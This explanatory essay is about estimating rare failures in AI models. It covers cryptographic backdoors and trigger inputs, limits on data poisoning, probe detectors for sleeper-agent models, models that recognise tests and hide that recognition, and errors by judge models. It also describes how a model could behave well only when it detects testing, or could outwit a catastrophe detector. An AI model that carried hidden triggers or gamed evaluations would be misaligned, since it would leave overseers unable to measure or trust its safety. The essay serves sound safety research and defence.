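The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an extreme case. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well unless its prompt contained those two primes. The model could check for them with one multiplication, but nobody can write a prompt that contains them. Even a developer who understood the model perfectly couldn't produce an example of the failure. If somebody later factored the number, they could trigger it.

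A developer who found the check inside the model could make it always pass and then see what the model did. But the check might be too tangled to recognise. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the less contrived example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can put that date in a prompt but can't include real news from 2032.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a trigger that no feasible test will find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can then tell a customer how to alter a few digits of an application so that the model approves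 it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered and unaltered models disagree, even if they can query both.

That result holds for any classifier, but it covers only testers who see just the model's answers. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can tamper with the model so that no efficient test can tell it from a clean one, even with access to all its parameters and training data. The trainer follows the correct procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses.

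These theorems rule out a general test that would clear any model from an untrusted supplier. They don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, because the constructions need someone to deliberately build the model around a secret. The stronger result doesn't cover large language models. A customer could defend against a backdoor without detecting it, either by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the training ran correctly, or by adding noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. The noise works only if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Further training may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

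An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data is more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training on a set of examples installs a trigger rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and reconstruct the rule. This attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In tests on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

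This makes training on examples less likely to create a cryptographic trigger by accident. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a developer who has never seen the failure has none. In the RSA-2048 case, there would be no examples even if everyone knew the rule.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A developer who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when a user sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

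1. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

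The defender can learn from random examples how the function usually behaves, predict its answer to the input in question, and raise an alarm if the actual answer differs. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d · ε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is, and ε is the fraction of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the chance of error is on the order of one in a million. If d is a billion, the theorem may guarantee nothing better than guessing.

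With realistic computing power, the defence works for functions that are easy to learn but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, fails for general computer circuits. The trigger must also be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could hide it.

The practical results are better than this theory guarantees. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector for the Sleeper Agents models. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and again followed by "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, and the detector measures how far each new prompt's activations lie along it. This method requires no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it doesn't use the model's response.

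The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggering prompt higher than a random harmless one, was above 99%. Guessing would give 50%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that planting the backdoor left an unusually obvious mark. Anthropic warns that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such mark.

Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms when the trigger is very rare. In a system that receives a billion prompts a day, a detector that flagged one ordinary prompt in 1,000 would raise a million false alarms for each case of failure C. Detecting a trigger also doesn't necessarily make it possible to suppress the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly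 but didn't control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model's recognition of a test can work like a trigger. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 responses in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured failure rate will be one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be zero however many responses the developer samples. Importance weights can't correct this, because they are used to estimate the failure rate on the test prompts, and that rate really is low.

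In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The transcripts' style also affected the answers. Every model in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and replacing up to nine of the last messages in a conversation didn't remove such differences.

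Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who read only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

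These figures measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. During a test, a model may not consider the question, or may not act on its answer. But in other experiments that the same paper cites, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. The resulting error can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because its actions have no consequences there.

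One remedy is to make tests look more like real use, as OpenAI does by replaying conversations. Another is to check the activations for signs that the model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In other studies that Li and colleagues describe, changing activations linked to recognition altered safety-related behaviour. A developer could therefore suppress those activations and repeat the test, but a change in behaviour might be partly a side effect of the suppression.

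### When the judge is wrong

Suppose failure B occurs at its usual rate of one in ten million, and the developer samples a billion responses from ordinary traffic. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses. It will flag about 90 of the 100 real failures, along with about 100,000 harmless responses, so the estimated failure rate will be a thousand times too high. If B disappeared, the expected number of flags would fall by 90. The actual number varies by about 316 between samples by chance, so the developer couldn't tell from it whether B existed.

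To measure B's rate to within 10% by subtracting the expected false alarms, the developer would have to know the judge's false alarm rate to within one in 100 million. Measuring it that precisely would take about a trillion correctly labeled harmless responses.

A second judge can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. In this table, both judges have the same error rates, and a response counts only if both flag it:

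| Judges | Real failures flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 100,000 |
| Two judges with independent errors | 81 | 10 |
| Two judges, where the second repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 |

Two language models with similar training may well share more than 1% of their mistakes. People could also review the first judge's flags. At a minute per flag, that would take one person about 1,700 hours, which is feasible for a large company if people can recognise the failure that quickly.

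More capable judges agree more closely with human experts, as OpenAI found with severity ratings. But even good agreement on a small set of examples is weak evidence about very rare errors. By the rule of three, a judge would have to label 30 million harmless responses without a false alarm to support the claim that its false alarm rate is below one in ten million.

Failures that the judge misses are harder to deal with, because they leave no flags to review. In one example from the Sleeper Agents models, the secure and insecure programs looked much alike, and telling them apart required knowing how attackers break into databases. A judge without that knowledge would approve both, and sampling more programs wouldn't change the result.

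Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the judge always recognises half of B's wordings and always misses the rest. Training that eliminates the recognisable half would reduce the measured rate to zero but the true rate only by half, leaving only cases that the judge misses.

Some harms also aren't visible in the response. A command to delete a file may be correct or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a detector that estimates how likely an output is to cause a catastrophe, and warns that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. A stronger judge could miss fewer harms, but the developer would need another way to check the judge on harms that people also overlook.

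### Failures too dangerous to provoke

Although importance sampling needs far fewer responses than plain sampling to estimate a failure rate with the same precision, it needs about as many failures. The developer can keep harmful texts on a secure computer, but if the failures are database deletions by an agent with access to a live system, importance sampling causes about the same damage as plain sampling in far less time.

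Schwarzer and Niekum raise this objection to importance sampling and warn that deliberately causing severe failures "may itself be dangerous, even during evaluation". They prefer to extrapolate from milder results and tested their own training method on a harmless password game. A developer who follows them has to rely on the trend continuing or on the harmless task resembling the dangerous one.

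A simulated environment lets an agent fail without damaging anything real. Another model couldn't tell the results of OpenAI's simulated tools from real ones, but that test didn't measure whether the simulation predicts very rare, severe failures. The agent could still recognise the simulation from other clues. A simulation also reproduces only the consequences that its designers included. For example, it can record that an agent emailed a stranger, but the stranger's real reply might have led the agent to do something much worse.

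### Estimating a failure from the model's structure

The most ambitious alternative is to analyze how a model works and calculate how often it would fail, without making it fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed looking for such methods because adversarial training can miss a deceptive model's failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines a plan to monitor a model during training, identify structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour. Given a description of the prompts the model will receive, the program would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and further training would lower that estimate. The developer wouldn't need an example of the failure, so nobody would have to provoke anything dangerous, and there would be no test for the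 model to recognise.

This is still a hope. The activation extrapolation that Wu and Hilton tested is an early step towards it, but it did worse than importance sampling even on very small models. The estimate would also depend on an accurate description of the prompts and a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply, and it would miss any kind of harm the definition left out.
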